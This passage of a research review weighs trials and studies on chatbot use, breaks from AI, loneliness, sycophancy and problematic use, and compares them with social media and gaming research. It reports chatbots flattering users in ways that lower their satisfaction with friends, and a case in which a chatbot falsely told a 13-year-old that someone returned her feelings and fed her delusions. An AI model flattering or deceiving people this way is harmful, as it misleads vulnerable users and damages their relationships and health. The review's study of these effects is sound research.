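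The team had registered a plan to compare loneliness at the start and end of the trial, but its main analysis used all five surveys, which made the trial more precise than planned. That is a sensible use of the data, and an analysis closer to the original plan gave estimates of similar size and direction, though those estimates were not necessarily significant. In the main analysis, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one found 2.8 percent of the time. The team had named two main hypotheses in advance, one about loneliness and one about mood, and did not adjust for testing both. The simplest adjustment would double the figure to 5.6 percent, just over the usual 5 percent limit for statistical significance.

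The Facebook and Instagram experiment is much stronger here because it had tens of thousands of participants and the researchers made only minor changes to their plan. Many of the smaller social media trials have the same problem as the AI trial, or a worse one.

#### Drop-out

In the AI trial, 14 percent of the 14-day group and 26 percent of the one-day group did not complete the final survey. The difference may be due to the bonus for keeping to the break, which was $80 for the 14-day group and only $5.71 for the one-day group. If the people who left the one-day group had become less lonely than those who stayed, that group would appear lonelier than it really was, and the benefit of giving up AI would be overestimated.

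Drop-out could explain part of the result but, on a rough calculation, probably not all of it. If the one-day group had lost no more people than the other group, the extra drop-outs would have made up about 14 percent of those remaining. For their absence alone to produce a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, they would have to have improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than those who stayed (0.10 / 0.14), which is a lot in two weeks. In the Facebook and Instagram experiment, the groups' drop-out rates differed by only about two percentage points.

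#### Paid volunteers

Both kinds of trial included only people who were willing to give up the service for a modest payment. Anyone who could not face two weeks without ChatGPT or Instagram would probably refuse, so the trials likely missed the people of most interest to research on problematic use. Fewer than one percent of those invited completed the Facebook and Instagram experiment. Zhao's team asked about problematic AI use at the follow-up and found that it had fallen in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

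#### Knowing who is taking a break

People who give up ChatGPT for a trial know they are doing so, and their expectations may affect how they say they feel. A critic of a social media trial, quoted in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025), argued that people who have heard that a break is good for them will report feeling better after one. The AI trial reduces this problem by including a group that gave up AI for one day, but people may still expect less from one day than from fourteen.

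At follow-up, the 14-day group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group did (−0.43), but the ChatGPT records that 326 people shared showed no significant difference. The records cover only some participants and leave out other assistants, so both results could be accurate. But participants may also have reported using AI less because they thought the researchers hoped for that, and their answers about loneliness could have been biased in the same way. However, people who wanted to please the researchers would presumably have reported better moods too, and moods did not improve significantly.

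### Whether the same things change

| Outcome | Without social media | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Slightly better: 0.060 for Facebook, 0.041 for Instagram | No significant change |
| Loneliness | 0.24 lower across five trials, not significant | 0.10 lower, significant |
| Contact with people | More socialising in the 2018 Facebook trial | More people and more contact in person |
| Use after the break | Much lower for Facebook in 2018 | Lower by people's own account, not clearly in the records |

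Taking a break from social media and taking a break from AI could have the same effects, even though only the social media break had a significant effect on mood and only the AI break had one on loneliness. The AI trial had 625 people, so it could easily have missed an effect on mood as small as Facebook's. Its estimated difference in mood at the follow-up was 0.076, slightly above Facebook's 0.060, but with so few people it could have been chance. For loneliness, the estimate for social media was larger than the one for AI, though not statistically significant.

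The results agree best on contact with people. People who gave up Facebook in 2018 and people who gave up AI in 2026 both reported more of it, which is experimental evidence that each displaces some contact with others. But later phone data show that people who leave Facebook spend most of the time they save on other apps, and people who leave Instagram spend all of it there. The AI trial has no such record of how people used the time they saved.

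The two breaks also affect contact with friends differently. People who leave Instagram stop seeing posts from friends who are still there, which may be why some people feel lonelier during a break. Giving up ChatGPT doesn't make friends any harder to reach, and it gives people a new reason to call them.

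## Experiments that assign people to talk with a chatbot

People who gave up AI for two weeks in the trial by Zhao and colleagues became slightly less lonely, but most of them had used it for practical tasks. Other researchers have done the opposite, randomly assigning people to talk with a chatbot, often about personal matters, and then measuring their loneliness and contact with others.

### Relief after one conversation

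The evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness comes mostly from short sessions. De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, asked people how lonely they felt before and after talking with a companion chatbot. A conversation reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person did, and more than watching YouTube videos. It also helped more than people had predicted. Another experiment compared a caring chatbot with an assistant that showed no empathy and a simple chatbot that could do only a few tasks. The chatbots' competence explained part of the reduction in loneliness, but feeling heard explained more.

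The Journal of Consumer Research published the final version in 2026. The Ukrainian news article *Штучний інтелект може зменшувати самотність, але є важливий нюанс* (InternetUA, 2026) describes similar findings from five British-led studies of 1,447 people. Participants who saw their chatbot as attentive, friendly and sensitive to their mood benefited more, but feeling better after a chat may also lead people to judge the chatbot more kindly.

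De Freitas and colleagues also followed people for a week and found that the companion reduced loneliness throughout. But relief from each conversation doesn't necessarily add up to a lasting change. Suppose a woman scores 50 on a loneliness scale before her evening chat and 45 after it, and is back at 50 by the next evening. If this continues for a month, a researcher who questions her before and after every chat will find a five-point improvement each day, but one who questions her only on the first and last mornings will find none.

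### Two or three weeks with a companion

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) looked for a lasting change. They randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Both groups typed alone for the same amount of time, so the main difference was whether they were talking with a chatbot. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots each week to prove they had done the task.

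Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", a scale that includes whether people feel they belong in their community. After one and two weeks, the Replika users wished more strongly for someone to talk to (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale after the first week), but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study.

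Some users nevertheless believed that Replika had helped them. The more human it seemed to them, the more they said it had improved their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day), but their social health scores were no better than those of other users. Praise from enthusiastic users is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has improved their social lives.

With 155 people, the Replika trial had an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the groups only if the true difference was at least about 0.45 standard deviations. That is more than four times the difference in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found after two weeks without AI. The trial's results make a large benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

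*Is a Random Human Peer Better than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared talking to a chatbot with texting a person. It studied 296 students in their first semester at university, when many people are looking for friends. Each student was assigned to text a randomly chosen fellow student, chat with a supportive AI "friend" or write one sentence in a journal every day for two weeks. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). The chatbot worked no better than the journal. Two of the researchers, Folk and Dunn, also ran the year-long survey of chatbot users in four countries.

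This seems to contradict De Freitas's result, in which a chatbot matched a person. The most likely explanation is that a chatbot can listen as a stranger would in a single session, but a stranger can become a friend over two weeks. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* reports that a third of the students who had texted each other exchanged contact details at the end, while very few of those assigned to the chatbot kept talking to it. The human pairs had an advantage, though, because they had met briefly in the laboratory before texting.

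Few of these students were very lonely at the start, so a chatbot could do little to reduce their loneliness. The trial therefore can't rule out that chatbots help very lonely people. In another experiment with college students, Lu and Guo found that Replika did ease loneliness, according to PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*. Those students probably knew which group was supposed to improve, so their expectations may account for some of the benefit.

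### More dinners alone in France

The largest trial found harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (*Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness*, 2026) asked a randomly chosen half of their French participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. The trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, 2026).

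Participants who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed. They also ate more dinners alone and spent less time with friends and family in person. Yet they rated the conversations as pleasant, so a company that measured only how much users enjoyed each chat would miss the harm.

The team's plan for the trial, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, set out two pairs of opposing predictions in advance. Talking to AI might help people work through their worries or make them dwell on them. It might give people the confidence to see others or become an easier alternative to seeing them. The results favour the pessimistic prediction in each pair. Since the researchers had not committed to either side, they had less reason to search the data for signs of harm.

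The abstract reports that these effects were consistently adverse but doesn't give their sizes. The team planned a trial large enough to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations, about the size of the improvement in mood from leaving Facebook, so even a statistically significant effect could be too small for most people to notice.

Counting dinners leaves less room for interpretation than asking about loneliness, and the count also seems to track how people feel. Using a quarterly French survey, Prati and Senik (2026) found in *Les malheurs du dîneur solitaire* that people who shared more meals were considerably happier, less lonely and more satisfied with life. But someone who feels low may turn down a dinner invitation, so the extra dinners alone in the AI group could be a result of feeling worse as well as a cause.

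Lost time does not convincingly explain these results, because participants had to hold only one brief conversation a day, which would rarely use up an evening. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations with AI might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, and leave a person less inclined to go out or call somebody. This resembles the sycophancy explanation, in which a chatbot's agreement damages a friendship without taking up much time.

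However, the design can't show that the AI itself was the cause. Participants in the AI group started using a chatbot and also started spending part of every day thinking about their feelings, goals and concerns. Writing about their troubles in a diary for four weeks might also make some people feel worse. A third group that kept a diary would have separated the two effects, as the journal group did in the trial by Li, Folk and colleagues. The participants also kept their own count of the days they talked to AI, and the researchers never saw the conversations.

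### Warmer and more flattering chatbots

Two other large trials varied how the chatbot behaved. They show which features matter but provide less evidence about whether people would be better off without a chatbot.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, made five versions of one AI model, from cold and formal to very warm. They identified a pattern in the model's internal activity that goes with friendly, relationship-seeking replies, then added or subtracted it while the model was running. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either emotional topics or government policy, for four weeks of short conversations every weekday.

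At first, people found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Warm versions also lifted people's mood slightly more after each conversation, but this benefit faded too. Attachment did not fade, and people who had used a warm version felt sadder when conversations ended (by 6 points out of 100) and were more inclined to seek AI company in the future. A moderately warm version had the strongest effects, and people liked the warmest one less.

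After the four weeks, users of the warm and cold versions were equally well off. Their scores for "social health", which combined loneliness with social contact, differed by 0.04 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.02 to 0.10. The trial was big enough to rule out all but a very small difference. People who had discussed their emotions had slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations, than those who had discussed policy.

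Kirk and colleagues also found that 23 percent of participants became sadder at parting over the month while their enjoyment fell, which they describe as a sign of dependency forming. If everyone's two ratings had simply drifted up or down at random, about a quarter of people would have shown the same combination, so the comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more for every 11 who had warm, emotional conversations instead of cold ones about policy.

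Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of chatbot flattery in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The three-week experiment included 1,364 American adults. Some had no assigned chatbot, while the others discussed personal dilemmas with one that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral or one that challenged them. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the person might be making a mistake, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that agreement could be harmful.

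Users of the agreeable chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than users of the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations), though they spent just as much time with other people. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by AI, by 0.56 points, but this gap was only 0.13 points among users of the agreeable one. The narrower the gap, the less satisfied people were with their social lives. This last link is a correlation, because the researchers randomly assigned the chatbots but not how understood people felt.

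After a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot, people similarly expected that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them, and they felt less need to discuss the problem further. These changes could plausibly lead to social withdrawal, but they did not do so over the three weeks.

The team also tested whether a chatbot's agreement makes people blame each other more, which would support the story of a student who quarrels with a friend and never apologises. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make them more likely to blame the other person or less able to see that person's side. This conflicts with the research cited by Nagata and colleagues, in which one sycophantic exchange made people less willing to accept responsibility. Sycophancy may therefore lower people's satisfaction with their friends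 more reliably than it causes rifts.

When 500 people tried all three styles without knowing which was which, 54.6 percent most wanted to continue with the agreeable, flattering one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### People who choose to talk more

In most trials, researchers set a minimum amount of use, and participants can go beyond it. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared what they had assigned with what people chose. They gave 981 people access to a chatbot for four weeks and randomly varied two things: whether it used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or left open. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. (A companion study of ordinary ChatGPT conversations, by Jason Phang of OpenAI and others, appeared at the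 same time, as *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* describes.)

None of the assigned differences had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whichever version they had.

The researchers did not assign heavy use, so the trial's evidence that heavy use causes harm is no stronger than a panel study's. In Folk and Dunn's panel, people who felt isolated went on to use chatbots more, which could link heavy use to worse outcomes even if the chatbot had no effect.

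The lack of a difference between versions also doesn't show that chatbots are harmless. As Guingrich and Graziano point out, everyone in the trial had one. If all nine combinations had increased loneliness equally, comparing them would still have shown no difference.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Loneliness or satisfaction | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
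| De Freitas and colleagues | One session | Videos, another person and other conditions | Less lonely straight afterwards | Not the question |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference | No significant difference in social health |
| Li, Folk and colleagues | 2 weeks | A stranger or a journal | No better than a journal | A third of human pairs swapped contact details |
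| Fang and colleagues | 4 weeks | Other versions of the chatbot | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions | No significant difference in social health | Included in social health |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3 weeks | A neutral version | Less satisfied with social life | No significant difference in time |
| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Usual behaviour | Lonelier | More dinners alone |

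Differences in trial length explain the largest gap in results, between relief after one session and no gain after several weeks. They can't explain why the French participants got worse while others did not, because three of the other trials lasted about as long.

The comparison group probably matters more here. The French team compared new daily conversations with life as usual. Fang's and Kirk's teams mainly compared one chatbot with another, which would miss any effect that all versions shared. Kirk and colleagues had a rough substitute for life as usual, a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the AI only once. People who discussed their emotions for a month ended up with about the same emotional health as this group (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error from −0.04 to 0.07). This is evidence against a sizeable harm, but the researchers did not assign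 people to the two groups at random, and a harm of 0.04 standard deviations would still fit within the margin of error.

Sample size could explain much of the remaining disagreement. If a month of personal conversations made people 0.06 standard deviations lonelier, the French trial would probably detect it, but Guingrich and Graziano, with 155 people, would almost always find no significant difference.

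The effect of the conversation's subject differed between trials. In Kirk's trial, emotional topics led to slightly worse emotional health than policy topics did, while in Fang's, personal and non-personal conversations had similar results. The findings may differ because Fang's team divided fewer people among more groups. It is also unclear who is most at risk. Ibrahim and colleagues thought people with weak social ties might be more affected by flattery, but found no sign of this.

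All these trials share the limitation that participants had agreed to talk to whatever chatbot the researchers gave them, and many would never have sought one out. A paid volunteer who chats for ten minutes a day is in a different situation from a lonely teenager who finds Character.AI and can't stop using it. Assigned use may do less harm and less good than use people seek out, because the volunteers don't care much about the chatbot.

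### Assigned posting and gaming

Very few researchers have assigned people to use the older media more. In *Does Posting Facebook Status Updates Increase or Decrease Loneliness?* (2013), Deters and Mehl asked randomly chosen students to post more status updates than usual for a week and gave the others no instructions. The students who posted more became less lonely because they felt more in touch with their friends. The benefit did not depend on whether friends replied.

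So using social media more for a short time can ease loneliness, as it can with chatbots. Feeling heard may be part of the reason in both cases, since a student who gets no reply can still imagine friends reading the post. But unlike messages to a chatbot, the posts went to real friends, who might mention them the next day. The posting experiment lasted only a week, so it can't show whether the relief would have faded, as the benefit of a warm chatbot did in Kirk's trial.

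For gaming, the closest match is *Beyond Self-Selection in Video Game Play* (2007), in which Joshua Smyth randomly assigned 100 young people to play one of four types of game for a month. Those assigned an online role-playing game with thousands of players played for more hours than the others. They slept worse and said the game interfered more with their schoolwork and with seeing people. They also enjoyed it more, were more eager to keep playing and made more new friends.

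Players in Smyth's trial, like participants in the French chatbot trial, enjoyed the activity, wanted to continue and had less contact offline. But players who saw less of their old friends may have made new ones in the game, whereas the French participants who ate more dinners alone had only the chatbot. Smyth did not set out to measure loneliness, so we can't tell from his trial whether the new friends made up for the lost contact.

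## Usage records, users' own accounts and clinical cases

Surveys and trials mostly miss the heaviest users. To find them, researchers have turned to usage records, internet forums and clinics.

### Emotional conversations with ChatGPT

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked for signs of emotional use in more than three million conversations, starting in late 2024. To protect users' privacy, the team used an AI model to check the conversations against set questions, such as whether the user sounded lonely or ChatGPT had used a pet name.

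The team focused on people who ranked among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode on at least one day. About 6,000 of them spoke mostly English. Most of these people rarely talked to ChatGPT about their feelings, showing any given sign in fewer than 1 percent of their conversations, or never. The signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations.

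Averages across all conversations hide a small group of users who often sound lonely. Suppose 1,000 people have 100 conversations each, and 100 of these people sound lonely in 30 of their conversations while the other 900 sound lonely in one. Only 3.9 percent of all conversations then sound lonely, but 10 percent of the users account for 77 percent of those conversations.

Among people with at least 14 days of use, emotional signs mostly held steady or became less frequent over the three-month study, but they became more frequent for a small group. This is evidence against the idea that heavy users generally become dependent, though Phang and colleagues could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else in people's lives caused the increases. The figures also probably overstate emotional use of ChatGPT as a whole, since most signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text.

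### Companionship on Character.AI

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where chatbots play fictional characters, romantic partners or therapists. Of these, 237 also donated a total of 4,664 chat sessions, with about 100 messages in each.

Only 11.8 percent gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but when people described their chatbot in their own words, 51 percent called it something like a friend or partner. Of the donors, 92.9 percent had at least one session that the team classed as companionship. That figure probably overstates companionship use, because one session was enough and a love scene in a fictional story could count.

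People who used Character.AI mainly for company had lower wellbeing than those who used it equally intensively for other reasons (a coefficient of −0.48). More intensive use was associated with higher wellbeing among people who came for other reasons (0.30), but the association was close to zero among those who came for company (0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01).

This difference appeared when the researchers used people's stated main reason, but not when they used the descriptions or the chats. Their measure of intensity also covered how much chatbots were part of daily life and how proud people were of using them, so it is not a count of hours. The finding that companionship users had lower wellbeing is better supported, because it appeared with all three measures.

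People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use a chatbot for company, as the compensation explanation predicts. But they had lower wellbeing whether or not they used a chatbot this way, so there was no sign that the chatbot made up for missing friends. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 439 of 1,182 Character.AI users answered a second survey about a year later. Those who were then using chatbots more intensively spent less time with people in person (−0.17).

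### How people misjudge their own use

People often misjudge what they use AI for. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) compared people's descriptions of their AI use with the chat histories they donated, and only 12 of 52 correctly named their most frequent use. They especially underestimated how often they asked subjective personal questions. When a use of this kind was among a person's actual top three, the person ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for other uses. Surveys that ask people whether they confide in chatbots may therefore miss many who do.

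For the older media, researchers have mostly compared the time people report with the time software records. *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use* describes an early study in which 49 students reported spending an average of 145 minutes a day on Facebook, but software on their computers recorded 26. The software did not track their phones, so the real gap was probably smaller. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) combined many such comparisons and found that people's estimates rarely match the records and that scores for problematic use correspond to them even less closely.

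Addiction scores are not meant to measure hours, so a weak match with recorded time does not make them invalid, but it casts doubt on findings that rely on people's estimates of their own time. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared estimated and recorded time in 495 adolescents. Social media addiction scores had a coefficient of 0.15 with the time they reported and 0.06 with the time their phones recorded. Teenagers who feel that their use is out of control may also overestimate how long they spend online. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites evidence that more depressed and lonelier people make larger errors in their estimates, so these errors can distort the correlations of time spent with depression and loneliness.

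### Three kinds of compulsive use on Reddit

Usage records show what people do, but not whether they have tried to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments, from 14 forums, in which people described their own addictive use of chatbots. The researchers think people are drawn in by getting exactly what they want with almost no effort, which they call the "AI genie" phenomenon.

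They sorted 224 of the entries into three types:

- **Escapist roleplay (125 entries).** People became absorbed in stories they created with chatbots, often involving favourite characters or celebrities. Some already had a habit of daydreaming so much that it disrupted their lives.
- **Pseudosocial companions (86).** People became attached to a chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist. Loneliness was common.
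- **Epistemic rabbit holes (13).** People could not stop asking questions and sometimes told themselves that this was productive.

Symptoms appeared in 197 entries. The table gives their frequency among the entries of each type that mentioned at least one.

| Symptom | Escapist roleplay (83 entries) | Pseudosocial companions (58) | Epistemic rabbit holes (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | 66% | 47% | 4 entries |
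| Conflict with other activities | 34% | 33% | 6 entries |
| Trouble managing emotions | 17% | 36% | 2 entries |
| Relapse | 23% | 22% | None |
| Withdrawal | 17% | 22% | 1 entry |
| Mood modification | 13% | 19% | 2 entries |
| Changes in thinking | 12% | 10% | 3 entries |

One user described repeatedly deleting and reinstalling a chatbot app, losing interest in old hobbies and feeling chest pain when doing anything else. Others thought their writing had got worse. These accounts are good evidence that some people experience chatbot use much as problem gamers experience gaming.

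The list includes all of Griffiths's six components of addiction except tolerance, which is hard to judge with AI. The Reddit users were not answering a questionnaire, so they may have had symptoms they did not mention.

In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, Shen calls the paper the first to make a strong case for AI addiction. But the team found the entries by searching for words such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", so it was bound to find people who saw their problem as an addiction. Readers also can't tell from the numbers which type is most common among chatbot users, because someone who asks ChatGPT questions all night may think of it as a research habit and never post about it.

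#### The closest older problems

Escapist roleplay with a chatbot most resembles problematic gaming, especially in online role-playing games. In both, people take on another identity in an invented world, and escape is a motive, as it was for Kardefelt-Winther's World of Warcraft players. But chatbot roleplay has no obvious equivalent of advancing in a game, and it offers less chance of making friends because it needs no other players.

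Epistemic rabbit holes resemble compulsive web browsing. One person compared the two and found AI search harder to resist because the answers were so varied. This type is based on only 13 cases, and it may turn out to be the same internet habit carried out with a faster tool.

Pseudosocial companionship has no close equivalent in problematic internet, social media or gaming use. Lonely people also turn to social media, but to reach other people, who may ignore them or disagree. Fans can become attached to a celebrity they follow online, but the celebrity doesn't answer every message. Attachment to a companion chatbot is one-sided like a fan's, but the chatbot replies constantly, as in a close relationship.

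#### How people tried to stop

In 79 of the entries, people said whether a way of stopping had helped. The most common was to use the chatbot less or delete it, which 13 people found helpful and 15 did not. People reported more success with replacing it with hobbies or similar activities, such as writing stories or role-playing with other people, which they said had helped in 18 of 19 entries. Some replaced chatbots with gaming, which could become a problem too.

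Spending more time with other people helped all four people in the companion group who had tried it, but none of the three in the roleplay group. This would make sense if the companion group wanted company and the roleplay group wanted a story, but seven people are too few to tell. People who managed to stop may also be more likely to write about what worked.

### Young adults who call themselves dependent

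People who worry about depending on AI sometimes mean something very different from the Reddit cases. For *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) collected written accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. They recruited participants through a survey site and a newsletter for interns.

Of the 290, 74 agreed that they were dependent. They typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but session length did not differ significantly. Only five of them used chatbots for reasons related to companionship.

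Existing dependence scales mostly failed to identify these 74 people as dependent. On average, they disagreed with the scales' statements, including one about feeling uneasy or upset without AI. When they explained what they meant by dependence, they described turning to AI first for everything and handing over their learning, decisions and emotional problems to it. One relied on it to pass a maths class. A programmer who now mostly reviewed AI-written code felt their coding skills were fading.

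This is cognitive over-reliance, which fits none of the three Reddit types well and has no close equivalent in gaming or social media use. The accounts aren't enough to confirm that skills declined, because people can misjudge this in either direction. The Turkish students who learned less with GPT Base, for example, did not notice that they had.

### What clinicians have seen

Clinicians can compare one gaming patient with another because they have an agreed diagnosis. For AI they have only individual cases, which vary widely.

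"Hailey", the patient in *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*, was a woman in her mid-20s with anxiety and depression. She had long doubted her own judgement and sought reassurance from other people. She told her therapist she was worried about becoming dependent on ChatGPT, and she found it hard to complete tasks alone. She still saw her friends, so her case is more like the young adults' accounts than like severe gaming disorder.

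Vasiliu describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression whose case is closer to an addiction. He had ChatGPT play five lovers, all modelled on the same idol, and spent about two hours a day with them. His sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two caring sisters and rule out romance, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. The treatment changed the content of his conversations but let him keep using ChatGPT, an approach that would be difficult to apply to a video game.

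Earlier mental health problems appear in cases of both gaming addiction and excessive AI use. Research that Shen and colleagues cite found that many people with gaming addiction already had low wellbeing, and that loneliness and poor self-control predicted the addiction. Hailey and the man with five lovers also had psychiatric histories.

#### Severe withdrawal

Hikikomori, a Japanese term for shutting oneself away at home for months or years, is the most extreme social withdrawal associated with gaming. A patient who plays all day may have withdrawn for other reasons and be playing to fill the time.

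The same question of which came first arises in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, by Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026). A 19-year-old man came to a first-episode psychosis clinic because he was withdrawing from people, behaving oddly and finding coded messages in online media. During treatment, he went from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. His withdrawal therefore began before his heaviest chatbot use, and psychosis alone can cause withdrawal. He also seems to have moved from older media to AI.

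#### When the chatbot supports a delusion

Some cases involve harm that has little to do with time spent online. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Over three months she had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot, which falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings and suggested that she had supernatural powers. Games and social feeds can also feature in delusions, but they don't usually respond to a user's beliefs and elaborate on them as a chatbot can.

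Even this case does not show that the chatbot caused her illness. She had a mild fever and had not slept at all, so a physical illness or lack of sleep might have contributed. She may also have sent more messages because she was becoming ill.

*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from people who knew them. ChatGPT featured in 68 percent and Character.AI in 8 percent, but ChatGPT has far more users, so the difference doesn't show that it is more dangerous. The reports and clinical cases show that severe harm occurs alongside heavy chatbot use, and clinicians can use them to learn what to look for. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, so they can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. They also don't establish how often the chatbot is to blame.

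### Treatment

Cognitive behavioural therapy, the best-supported treatment for problematic gaming, helps people recognise what triggers their use and practise responding differently. Shen and colleagues cite research that describes medication, monitoring of use and support from other patients as further options for behavioural addictions. Monitoring has shown promise for problematic smartphone use. Vasiliu mentions cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness training for problematic social media use.

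Vasiliu found no evidence-based treatment for problematic chatbot use. Treatments for problematic gaming could reasonably be used for someone who can't stop role-playing with a chatbot, but learning to resist cravings may do little for a student who has none and can't write an essay without a chatbot. That student probably needs practice at writing.

The first treatment study for problematic AI use tested exercise. In *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) invited students with raised questionnaire scores to play sports of their choice for 90 minutes, three times a week, for six months. Among the 30 students in the analysis, the average score fell from 48.9 to 34.5 on a scale from 16 to 80, and 25 returned to the normal range.

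There was no comparison group, so the exercise may not have caused the improvement. People chosen for high scores tend to score lower the next time, because some of them were having an unusually bad week. The average in the original survey was 38.05. If scores six months apart correlated at 0.7, which is only an assumption, the expected second score without any treatment would be:

38.05 + 0.7 × (48.87 − 38.05) = 45.6

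That would explain about 3 of the 14 points. Changes between the summer, when the study began, and the following January could explain more, as could students' wish to please their coaches. The researchers also left out two students whose exercise was insufficient or poorly documented, and including them might have weakened the result.

Scores for harm to learning and work fell by an average of 2.83 points. If the scores were whole numbers, the reported statistics are possible only if 25 students improved by exactly three points and the other five by exactly two. Thirty people rarely respond to any treatment so uniformly, which is a reason for particular caution.

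The questionnaire also defined AI broadly enough to include feeds chosen by algorithms. A student who spent less time scrolling through short videos could therefore have lowered her "AI addiction" score without using ChatGPT any less. A better trial would ask about chatbots separately and randomly assign some students to wait six months before starting to exercise.

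## Whether heavy AI use is an addiction, and whether it is a new one

Clinicians have no agreed diagnosis for people who can't stop talking to a chatbot, and researchers disagree about whether clinicians need one. Some think heavy AI use can become a behavioural addiction, as gaming can. Others think the evidence is too weak for that label, or that lonely and anxious people now use AI much as they used games and social media before. Still others think AI causes a new kind of problem, because it answers its users, adapts to them and does their work.

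People on different sides of this dispute can both be right. Someone who was lonely before using a chatbot can still become addicted to it, and that addiction may not be a new kind even though the product is new.

### The argument for addiction

*Can ChatGPT Be Addictive?* (Yankouskaya, Liebherr and Ali, 2025) describes several ways ordinary use could become compulsive. ChatGPT answers every question politely, however personal or trivial, and can refer back to earlier conversations, so people may feel that it knows them. Users can also become so absorbed that they lose track of time.

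A chatbot can also be easier company than friends, who may be busy, upset or disappointing, because it is always available and fairly predictable. Yankouskaya and colleagues apply social exchange theory, which holds that people pursue relationships whose rewards outweigh their drawbacks. Since talking to ChatGPT takes almost no effort, some people may come to prefer it and let their friendships lapse.

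Their argument about work has no close parallel in gaming. Someone finishes a report quickly with ChatGPT, which feels good, so she takes on more projects. Soon she can't keep up without it, and an outage makes her afraid of falling behind. Reliance on its advice could grow similarly. A person who asks about small decisions may lose confidence in her own judgement and start asking about large ones.

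Yankouskaya and colleagues compare these patterns to tolerance, withdrawal and conflict with the rest of life, but the comparison is loose. Tolerance means needing more of an activity to get the same satisfaction, but the woman with more projects uses ChatGPT more because she has more to do. People also lose track of time when reading a good novel. Yankouskaya and colleagues use "addiction" to mean a tendency towards dependence, not a condition that meets formal criteria, and they leave later studies to test whether the components model and I-PACE fit AI.

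In the Reddit accounts that Shen and colleagues analysed, some users deleted a chatbot app, reinstalled it and neglected everything else. This behaviour looks much more like gaming disorder than like an employee's reliance on a useful tool.

### The argument that the label is premature

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, object that new technologies have repeatedly caused moral panics, especially when people adopted them quickly. They say that researchers should call a behaviour addictive only if there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and that research on chatbots had not provided this evidence. They counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders.

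They also worry that the label could lead doctors to treat people who have no disorder and governments to restrict tools that help most of their users.

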